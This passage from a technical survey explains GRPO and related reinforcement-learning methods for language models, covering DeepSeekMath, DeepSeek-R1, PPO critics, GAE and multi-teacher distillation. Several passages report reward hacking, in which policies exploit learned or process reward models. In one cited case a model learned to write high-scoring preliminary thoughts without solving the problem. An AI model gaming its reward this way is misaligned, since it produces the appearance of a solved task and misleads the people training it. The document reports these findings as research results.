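$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Adding 5 to every score under one prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so nothing in the training makes a score of 3 on one prompt comparable with a score of 3 on another. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, had pointed out four months earlier that such a shift can change the result of PPO training, because the critic has to learn each prompt's arbitrary offset. Subtracting a group mean removes the offset exactly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives the same account of why GRPO needs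 no scale common to different prompts. RLOO has this property as well.

The third reason probably mattered little in DeepSeekMath's own run. Shao and colleagues built the training set for their reward models using the method from *Math-Shepherd* (2023), an earlier paper by an overlapping group. That method labels each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one, then trains the reward model to predict the label. The resulting score estimates the probability that a solution is right, which means the same thing on every prompt. A checker's 0 and 1 also mean the same thing on every prompt, so only the first two reasons apply to training on right-or-wrong rewards.

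### The objective, step by step

For each prompt $x$, the old policy writes $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and a reward model or a checker gives each one a score $r_i$. The trainer then normalises the scores within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$.

In the running example, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so a right answer has advantage $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and a wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$:

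$$A = (1.73,\ 1.73,\ -0.58,\ -0.58,\ -0.58,\ -0.58,\ -0.58,\ -0.58).$$

These are about twice the leave-one-out values. They use the standard deviation with $G$ in the denominator, following *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025). With $G-1$, they would be 1.62 and $-0.54$. If all the scores are equal, the formula gives $0/0$, which Vojnovic and Yun set to zero.

Each answer contributes one quantity $J_i$ to the objective, and the policy changes so as to increase the average of these over all answers and prompts:

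$$J_i(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}}{T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of its token $t$. The expression with the minimum is PPO's clipped objective, with the group-relative advantage in place of the critic's. Dividing by $T_i$ averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer.

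The last term is the KL penalty. GRPO estimates the divergence at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1,$$

which is never negative. PPO for language models had subtracted the penalty from the reward. Under GRPO that would have put each answer's divergence into the group mean and standard deviation, and Shao and colleagues moved it into the loss to keep the advantages simple.

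The trainer may take several updates on this objective before the policy generates new answers. Shao and colleagues also described an iterative version with an outer loop, in which the current policy becomes the new reference model at the start of each round. The reward model also continues training on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, because a reward model trained on the early policy's answers may score the later policy's answers badly.

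### The training run

The reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, all from the earlier fine-tuning data. For each question, the policy generated 64 answers of at most 1,024 tokens. Lambert notes that GRPO often runs with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others for that prompt. The batch size was 1,024, which is 16 questions if the figure refers to answers. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04, the value *Math-Shepherd* had used with PPO. That $\beta$ later became the default in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library.

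The table gives accuracy without tools, in percent. The last two benchmarks are in Chinese, while the training questions were in English.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| MGSM-zh | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| CMATH | 84.6 | 88.8 |

The gains in Chinese are about as large as those in English, so the model did more than memorise the training questions. These figures cannot show how much the group baseline contributed, because they compare GRPO only with no reinforcement learning.

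The rewards in this run came from a learned reward model, although GRPO is now closely associated with checkers. Shao and colleagues had the correct answers and used them to label the reward model's training data. They considered graded scores useful because these let the update reinforce some answers more strongly than others. But normalisation can magnify meaningless differences between such scores. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, any difference in scores produces advantages of $+1$ and $-1$. Two correct solutions with scores of 0.96 and 0.95 would therefore receive the same advantages as a right answer and a wrong one. A checker would give both solutions a reward of 1, so the pair would have no effect on the update.

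### One update per batch

The policy took a single update after each round of sampling. On a first update every importance ratio is 1, so clipping never acted, and each answer's part of the gradient was

$$\nabla_\theta J_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{1}{T_i}\left(A_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1\right)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

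This is REINFORCE with a normalised group baseline and a pull toward the reference model. The pull is usually weak at $\beta = 0.04$. For a token twice as probable as it was under the reference model, it contributes $-0.02$, compared with advantages of 1.73 and $-0.58$ in the running example. Apart from this term, the first GRPO run differed from RLOO only in dividing by the standard deviation and by the length of the answer. Shao and colleagues derived the simplified gradient in an appendix, but in the name and main formula they presented GRPO as a form of PPO.

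Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, deliberately removed the ratio and the clipping. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem. Average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points. On two Chinese benchmarks, it rose by almost four points for both Qwen models and fell by 3.5 for the Llama model. The results vary too much to establish that the simpler method is better, but they give no sign that small models need PPO's ratio and clipping.

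When a trainer reuses its data, keeping the importance ratio without clipping can make results worse. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) added the ratio to a method that trains only on right answers. This improved results when they clipped the ratio, but otherwise made them worse than using no ratio at all. They suggest that clipping matters even if it is rare, because it affects the tokens whose probabilities have changed most.

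### GRPO against rejection sampling

The controlled experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. The simplest method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which the fine-tuned model generates answers once, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. In online RFT, the current policy generates new answers throughout training. Online RFT has the same gradient as REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline.

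On GSM8K and MATH, online RFT matched RFT early in training and later did much better. The early match is expected, since the current policy at first hardly differs from the model that generated the fixed answers. GRPO did better than online RFT, and Shao and colleagues attributed this to GRPO's ability to penalise wrong answers and to vary how strongly each answer affects the update. But online RFT took its rewards from the correctness rule and GRPO from the reward model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward.

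*Math-Shepherd* had already found the same order with PPO, which uses a critic rather than groups. The table shows its Mistral-7B results in percent.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| RFT | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO, one reward per answer | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO, a reward for each step | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Reinforcement learning from a reward model can therefore beat RFT without a group baseline.

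Xiong and colleagues later compared GRPO with RAFT, their version of online rejection sampling, using the same checker for both. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT averaged 52.3% on three mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 56.3%. Adding the importance ratio and clipping raised RAFT to 56.1%. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the improved RAFT reached 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%. The improved RAFT learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first hundred iterations, then slowed as its answers became less varied. Training on wrong answers seems to help mainly by delaying that loss of variety. How much it helps also depends on the model. When Carrino and colleagues set all negative advantages in GRPO to zero, the average score fell from 25.6% to 17.0% for the smallest Qwen model but only from 20.1% to 19.8% for Llama.

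Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beat their plain REINFORCE, which used rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ with no further baseline. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, plain REINFORCE pushes the model away from all of them, while GRPO gives the group zero weight. Removing the all-wrong groups from REINFORCE gave the largest improvement, and they concluded that this filtering accounts for most of GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE. That explanation looks incomplete, because subtracting the group mean also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, yet it did not raise the reward in the same tests.

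### A reward for each step

The best results on the 1.3-billion-parameter model came from a version of GRPO with step-by-step rewards. In this version, a process reward model scores each reasoning step separately instead of giving the whole answer one score. The trainer normalises all the step scores in the group using their common mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. If an answer has three steps with normalised scores of 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0, because the last step's score cancels the two positive ones, and tokens in the second and third steps get $-0.5$ and $-1$.

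*Math-Shepherd* obtained the labels for such a model without human annotators. A second language model wrote eight continuations from the end of each step, and the step counted as good if at least one reached the correct answer. An alternative label was the fraction of continuations that did, which estimates the probability of finishing correctly from that point. PPO's critic is trained to predict almost the same quantity, but for the current policy. So the strongest version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic but kept another network with a similar function, which was frozen during each round of policy training.

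Few developers adopted DeepSeekMath's step-level rewards. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, knew of only four papers, including *DeepSeekMath*, that had used them with GRPO. One difficulty is that a policy can learn to exploit a process reward model's errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) still gives this risk as a reason not to use one as the main reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute this to summing the scores of later steps, because the total can grow with the number of steps. When they trained on the sum, training collapsed almost at once, and the model learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. When they used the lowest later score instead, the model matched the accuracy of training on a checker's marks in 30% as many training steps. Shao and colleagues' runs with summed step scores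 improved, so summing does not always cause a collapse. Other methods combine step scores with the checker's mark. One described in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) adds the average step score to the mark and gives the total to the last token.

Sullivan and Koller's main result is that GRPO gives some credit to individual steps even with one reward per answer. Suppose that answers 1, 3 and 4 in the running example open with the same words. The shared tokens receive advantages of 1.73, $-0.58$ and $-0.58$, which average 0.19. This is the normalised advantage of an opening that leads to a right answer one time in three, in a group where the overall rate is one in four. The equivalence holds only if every token has equal weight, without the original division by answer length. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Once an answer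 diverges from all the others, the credit for its remaining tokens comes only from its own reward.

### Majority votes and the best of K answers

Shao and colleagues then sampled $K$ answers to each test question from the seven-billion-parameter model, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured how often the most common answer was right (Maj@K) and how often at least one answer was right (Pass@K). On both GSM8K and MATH, reinforcement learning raised Maj@K but not Pass@K. They concluded that this training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but had not improved its "fundamental capabilities".

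Training can improve majority-vote accuracy while barely changing Pass@64. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. With 64 samples, at least one is almost certain to be right, but the right answer wins the vote less than 5% of the time. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the right answer wins the vote more than 90% of the time, while Pass@64 stays almost the same because it was already near 100%.

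The finding comes from one model and two benchmarks, and Shao and colleagues thought their data might be part of the cause. They had taken all their questions from the earlier fine-tuning and sampled answers with a basic method, and they planned to try unfamiliar questions and tree search.

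## DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of GRPO

GRPO became well known in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models, both trained with GRPO. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, while R1, the version meant for users, went through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

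### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned. The developers skipped the usual training on worked examples because they suspected that human solutions would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. They used a prompt template to instruct the model to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags. One rule checked the answer, either against a known solution or by running code on test cases, and another checked the tags.

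The two rewards had equal weight, so the total was not strictly a right-or-wrong reward. But when every answer in a group has correct tags, they all get the same format reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks, although the first GRPO run had used one. Its developers had found that policies learn to exploit such models during long training runs, and that retraining the reward model takes a lot of compute.

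| Setting | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | learned reward model | fixed rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |

In each round, the policy wrote 8,192 answers, 16 to each of 512 questions. The trainer split these at random into 16 batches and made one update on each, so each step used 512 answers, the equivalent of 32 questions. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 650 rounds, and produced about 5.3 million answers. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy, because a policy trained for thousands of steps has to move far from its starting point.

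Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, without any reward for length. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length, so some of the late improvement came from allowing longer answers.

The run showed that a strong base model can learn long, self-correcting reasoning from rule-based rewards alone. It didn't show how much the group baseline contributed, because DeepSeek didn't report a run of the same size with another algorithm. In their conclusion, the developers credit "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" and don't mention GRPO.

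R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, after which it scored 59.0% on AIME. A stage of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, a second round of fine-tuning to 78.1%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning to 79.8%. The final stage improved general conversation much more, raising the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended replies, from 75.6 to 92.3. That stage included rewards from learned preference models, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led the policy to exploit them.

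### A clip range of ten

In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek set the clip range $\varepsilon$ to 10, fifty times the 0.2 that Schulman and colleagues suggested for PPO. Taken literally, this allows importance ratios from $-9$ to 11. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, so the lower bound never stops an update from making a token less likely. The upper bound stops an increase only when a token has become eleven times as probable as it was, which cannot happen to a token that started above about 9%. For a token with probability 0.05 under the old policy, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.06 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and at 0.55 with $\varepsilon = 10$.

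The developers say that a lower value can cut off the gradients of many tokens and make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable. They call the setting crucial but give no results for other values. Their explanation is plausible because the run made sixteen updates per round, compared with DeepSeekMath's one. By the last update, the policy has already changed fifteen times since it generated the answers, so many ratios can fall outside a narrow range.

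It is unclear which importance ratio DeepSeek clipped. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has one ratio for the whole answer, whereas DeepSeekMath's had one per token. If every token in a 10,000-token answer became just 0.1% more probable, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 22,000, far outside even this wide clipping range. Since the developers also refer to the gradients of individual tokens, they probably kept the token-level ratio in their code and simplified the formula for the paper.

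### PPO against GRPO on a smaller model

DeepSeek did compare GRPO with PPO on the MATH dataset, but with a much smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so only 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active for any one token. The results are in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

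PPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, did considerably worse than GRPO, but with $\lambda$ at 1.0 it nearly matched GRPO. Even at 0.95, the critic's predictions largely replace the final reward for tokens far from the end of the answer.

PPO therefore nearly caught up once it used its critic only as a baseline, as GRPO uses the group mean. The developers call GRPO "a more practical alternative" because PPO needs extra tuning and a second network, which they say matters most for large models and limited resources. They do not conclude that GRPO learns better. This is a fair reading of their result, although the tuning argument is weaker now that they have published the setting that works, $\lambda = 1.0$, which others can use as a starting point.

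The supplement also argues that critics are poorly suited to reasoning models. A critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is harder when the reasoning is long because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. The model may correct an early mistake later, so the mistake is weak evidence that the final answer will be wrong.

This is a good reason to expect little benefit from a critic, but a weaker reason to expect harm. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and still succeeds 55% of the time after a certain slip. The ideal prediction after the slip is 0.55, whether or not the model later corrects itself. When revision is common, the ideal prediction stays near the success rate $p$ for much of the answer. A critic that learned only $p$ would still provide a sound baseline, but would use far more computing resources than averaging a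 group. A critic's errors do more damage when $\lambda$ is below 1. The experiment on MATH did not test the argument directly, since it did not vary how much the model revised its work.

DeepSeek also argues that when PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, longer answers accumulate a larger total penalty, which may discourage the model from reasoning at length. But a PPO trainer could put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, so this argument doesn't justify removing the critic.

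### What a critic costs in memory

GRPO's memory saving is its easiest advantage to verify. DeepSeek notes that the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and each takes about 18 bytes per parameter in training. The totals for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3-Base are as follows.

| Stored for each trained model | Bytes per parameter | Terabytes at 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 16 bits, for computation | 2 | 1.3 |
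| Weights in 32 bits, for updating | 4 | 2.7 |
| Gradients | 4 | 2.7 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 5.4 |
| Total | 18 | 12.1 |

A policy and a critic together need 24.2 terabytes of memory, and a frozen reference model adds 1.3. Dropping the critic cuts the total by 47%, from 25.5 to 13.4 terabytes. The 12.1 terabytes saved equal the memory of about 150 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Storing some of these values at lower precision shrinks the policy and the critic alike, so the proportion saved stays about the same.

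The memory GRPO saves can determine whether a smaller research group can run an experiment at all. At seven billion parameters, GRPO needs 140 gigabytes, and adding a critic raises the total to 266. That means using four 80-gigabyte accelerators instead of two, before counting the working memory needed for long answers.

The saving in time is smaller. Training the critic adds roughly as much computation as training the policy, but generating the answers usually takes longer than either. Good software also makes memory less of an obstacle. DeepSeek's training system moves each model to ordinary memory or disk when it isn't needed, so a critic would take up no accelerator memory while the policy generated answers. A critic can be smaller than the policy, too. The calculation shows that the usual kind of critic needs a lot of resources, which is a reason to drop it only if it adds little to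 learning.

### Tuning and sampling

PPO's critic needs a learning rate, initial weights and a value of $\lambda$, and DeepSeek's experiment shows that a standard choice for just one of these can make a training run perform badly. GRPO replaces all three with the group size, which doesn't need precise tuning according to Gong and colleagues' error formula.

GRPO still needs tuning. DeepSeek changed the KL coefficient by a factor of forty between its two papers, and considered the clip range important enough to credit a developer, Zhibin Gou, with the idea of making it large. PPO has both settings and others, so GRPO has fewer in total, but it may not work well with every reasonable choice of values.

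Another partial explanation for GRPO's popularity is that answers to the same prompt can share some of the computation. The software can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every answer, and a checker can mark sixteen answers with little more work than marking one. But reusing the prompt saves little when each answer runs to tens of thousands of tokens, because the prompt is then a small part of the work.

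Long answers also vary widely in length. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes how one slow answer can delay a whole training step. Zhipu's engineers built a system that runs generation and training separately for tasks where the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. They kept groups for those tasks, so they evidently considered the baseline worth the trouble. In a later training stage that didn't need a baseline, they reduced the group size to one to get through more data.

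### A famous result and a copied recipe

None of these practical advantages was new in 2025. RLOO also had no critic and no $\lambda$, and Ahmadian and colleagues had published controlled comparisons with PPO the year before. But GRPO had been used to train R1, and other developers could download that model, read its training objective, and try the same thing on a small model with public mathematics problems. They probably chose GRPO over the nearly identical RLOO more because of R1's fame than because of any difference in learning. No experiment could establish this, but DeepSeek has published no result favoring GRPO over RLOO.

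The KL coefficient shows how settings spread without much testing. DeepSeekMath took its value from work with PPO, and that value became the default in the TRL library, although R1-Zero used one fortieth of it. The first version of the R1 paper gave the objective but not the settings, which DeepSeek added in the later revision, so early imitators had to use older values. The library default matters because thousands of other runs start from a value that a few researchers chose for one run.

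Dividing by the standard deviation became common in the same way. R1 kept it, and *GLM-5* describes its advantage as following "the original GRPO definition". None of DeepSeek's GRPO experiments compared training with and without this division. The group mean has firmer support, since theory shows that it reduces noise, and it performed about as well as a tuned critic in DeepSeek's comparison. R1's unusual clip range did not become standard. Zhipu's clipping limits for GLM-5 correspond to importance ratios between 0.8 and 1.28. Zhipu also describes that training as entirely on-policy, so these limits had no effect if each batch got only one update.

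### What open models used in 2026

DeepSeek still used GRPO in 2026, but for the narrower purpose of training specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and a smaller one with 284 billion. The company trained a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, programming or agent tasks, first on examples and then using GRPO with settings close to those in its earlier work. For tasks that a simple checker can't mark, the policy itself judged the answers against written criteria.

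Zhipu used two versions of the group baseline to train GLM-5. For mathematics, science and code, it sampled 32 answers to each problem, subtracted the group's mean reward and divided by the standard deviation. A large group is useful here because Zhipu selected problems that its previous model rarely or never solved. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 32 contains at least one right answer 81% of the time. For agent tasks, the formula in *GLM-5* subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

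Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, also subtracts the group mean without dividing. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives an objective that differs from GRPO in two other ways. A penalty on the squared logarithm of the importance ratio pulls each token back toward its old probability, and a token whose ratio leaves a set range has no effect on the update, whatever the sign of its advantage. The developers found this second rule essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the same mean baseline in the earlier Kimi K2. Moonshot's method is therefore group-relative but is not GRPO. Two other Chinese developers introduced methods of this kind in 2025, GSPO from Alibaba's Qwen team and CISPO from MiniMax, which changed how GRPO handles importance ratios but kept the comparison within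 a group.

These developers agree on GRPO's group mean but disagree about the standard deviation, the clipping and the penalty, which are the parts GRPO added to leave-one-out REINFORCE.

### Distillation takes over the last stage

The larger change in 2026 was in how developers combined what their models had learned. DeepSeek had trained its earlier models with a final stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from how a teacher model would have continued them. A single student learned from more than ten specialist models.

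The student minimises its KL divergence from the teachers:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k} w_k\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_k\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is teacher $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. In practice the student learns from the teacher that suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem.

Zhipu used a similar stage at the end of GLM-5's training, to recover skills that the model had partly lost as it moved from one kind of reinforcement learning to the next. The teachers were the final models from its earlier stages. *GLM-5* shows how closely the technique resembles a policy gradient. The objective stays the same, but each token's advantage becomes

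$$A_{t} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is $-1.61$. Every token gets its own advantage, without a checker or other answers to compare with. This is the stage where Zhipu set the group size to one.

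DeepSeek found this formula too noisy because it uses only the token that the student sampled. DeepSeek instead compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position. This takes more computation, since the vocabulary has over 100,000 entries, but gives more stable gradients. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same full-vocabulary comparison, with one teacher for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness and safety.

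Several other developers adopted distillation from multiple teachers. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) names Xiaomi as one of them, along with NVIDIA, which used the method for the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot used it for the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026). According to independent research notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine experts, each for one domain and one level of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model.

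Whether distillation produces better models is less clear. DeepSeek reports that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or with averaging the specialists' weights. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a comparison of all three approaches using the same specialists, in which the average scores were within 1.4 points of each other. Scores on single benchmarks differed by as much as 8.6 points, so the choice may depend on which skills a developer most wants to keep. Convenience probably matters too, because separate teams can train and test their specialists without waiting for one another.

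Reinforcement learning is still needed alongside distillation, because a student can copy only what some teacher can already do. In DeepSeek-V4, the specialist teachers still acquired their skills through GRPO, but a better baseline now improves the final model only by improving its teachers.

All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they use reinforcement learning, but they have not disclosed the objective, baseline or group size behind their current models. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tasks, and these were the best models overall. OpenAI, which introduced PPO, has not said whether its reasoning models still train with a critic.

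## Open-Reasoner-Zero, VAPO and the case for keeping a critic

A group-mean baseline gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistake in the last line also makes 9,000 tokens of sound reasoning less likely. An accurate critic could apply most of the penalty to the mistake. A critic also works with one answer per prompt, so training can cover more prompts and doesn't have to wait for the slowest answer in each group. These benefits should be largest for agents, which may take dozens of actions before a test checks the result, and whose answers take a lot of compute to generate.

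PPO had a poor record on long answers. Much of the trouble came from $\lambda$, which controls how much the advantages rely on the critic.

### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO computes its advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and others published in 2015. Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$, with $V_{T+1} = 0$. GAE first computes a difference for each token and then adds up the differences from that token onward:

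$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which language-model developers usually set to 1. With a checker, the difference $\delta_t$ is the change in predicted success from one token to the next, except at the last token, where it is the final reward $r$ minus $V_T$. Collecting terms gives

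$$A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1} V_{t+k} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}\, r \;-\; V_t.$$

The advantage is a weighted average of the later predictions and the final reward, minus the current prediction. The reward's weight in that average is $\lambda^{T-t}$, which can shrink quickly with distance from the end.

| $\lambda$ | 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
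| 0.95 | 0.006 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the reward arrives whole at every token. The intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, and with $\gamma = 1$ the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token:

$$A_t = (V_{t+1} - V_t) + (V_{t+2} - V_{t+1}) + \dots + (r - V_T) = r - V_t.$$

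Suppose a wrong answer has three steps: a good idea, then a slip, then a conclusion. The critic estimates the probability of success at 0.25 at the start, 0.70 after the good idea and 0.10 after the slip.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction or reward after | Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea | 0.25 | 0.70 | $-0.25$ | $+0.45$ |
| Slip | 0.70 | 0.10 | $-0.70$ | $-0.60$ |
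| Conclusion | 0.10 | 0 | $-0.10$ | $-0.10$ |

At $\lambda = 1$ the slip gets most of the penalty, but the update still makes the good idea less likely, because no token in a wrong answer can have a positive advantage as long as the critic's predictions lie between 0 and 1. The good idea becomes more likely only over many answers, because it leads to right ones more often. Lower values of $\lambda$ can reward a good step inside a wrong answer, but they also let the critic's errors bias the update.

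### Plain PPO against R1-Zero

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues at StepFun and Tsinghua University, 2025) used PPO almost unchanged, with both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set to 1 and no KL penalty. It trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B without any fine-tuning beforehand. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

In each step, the policy generated 64 answers to each of 128 prompts. The trainer then made one update to the policy and twelve to the critic. With only one policy update per batch, PPO's clipping had no effect, so the method was essentially REINFORCE with a learned baseline and advantages rescaled across the batch.

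DeepSeek had applied the R1-Zero recipe to the same base model, which allows a rough comparison with GRPO. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero recipe on Qwen2.5-32B (GRPO) | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (PPO) | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 1.1 points is about a third of a problem. The training data also differed, so the comparison suggests only that PPO with $\lambda = 1$ can match GRPO at this scale.

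Hu and colleagues also stress that they needed only a tenth as many training steps. But each of their steps used 8,192 answers, while DeepSeek's main R1-Zero run used 512 per step. Over about 1,200 steps, their model generated nearly ten million answers. If DeepSeek's run on Qwen also used batches of 512, it used fewer answers in total.

With 64 answers per prompt, a group mean would have estimated the success rate to within about 0.06, so the run was a weak test of the critic as a substitute for groups. It did show that $\lambda$ matters. With $\lambda$ at 1.0, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8, while at 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable. DeepSeek's smaller experiment with PPO had given a similar result.

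### Two biases in the critic

At ByteDance, standard PPO failed on the same base model. The model's AIME score fell as soon as training began, and its answers became much shorter. In *What’s Behind PPO’s Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) reasoned that the checker does not reward answers for being short, so the problem had to lie in the advantages. They plotted advantage against token position and found that the advantages of early tokens were too high.

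They traced this to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished text lower scores the earlier the text breaks off. Used as a critic, it therefore predicts values that rise along every answer, right or wrong. GAE counts each rise as a positive difference, and early tokens have more rises ahead of them than late ones, so training favoured early tokens and the answers shrank.

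The critic's training had another fault. PPO usually trains the critic to predict $A_t + V_t$, which under GAE is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the final reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward has almost no weight in the target for a token far from the end, so the critic learns mainly to match its own later predictions.

Yuan and colleagues made two fixes and called the result VC-PPO. They trained the critic before the policy, on answers from a fixed policy, with the final reward as the target. They also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic but kept it lower for the policy to reduce noise.

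| Method, with a context of 8,000 tokens | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.9$ | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.95$ | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.99$ | 41.9 |
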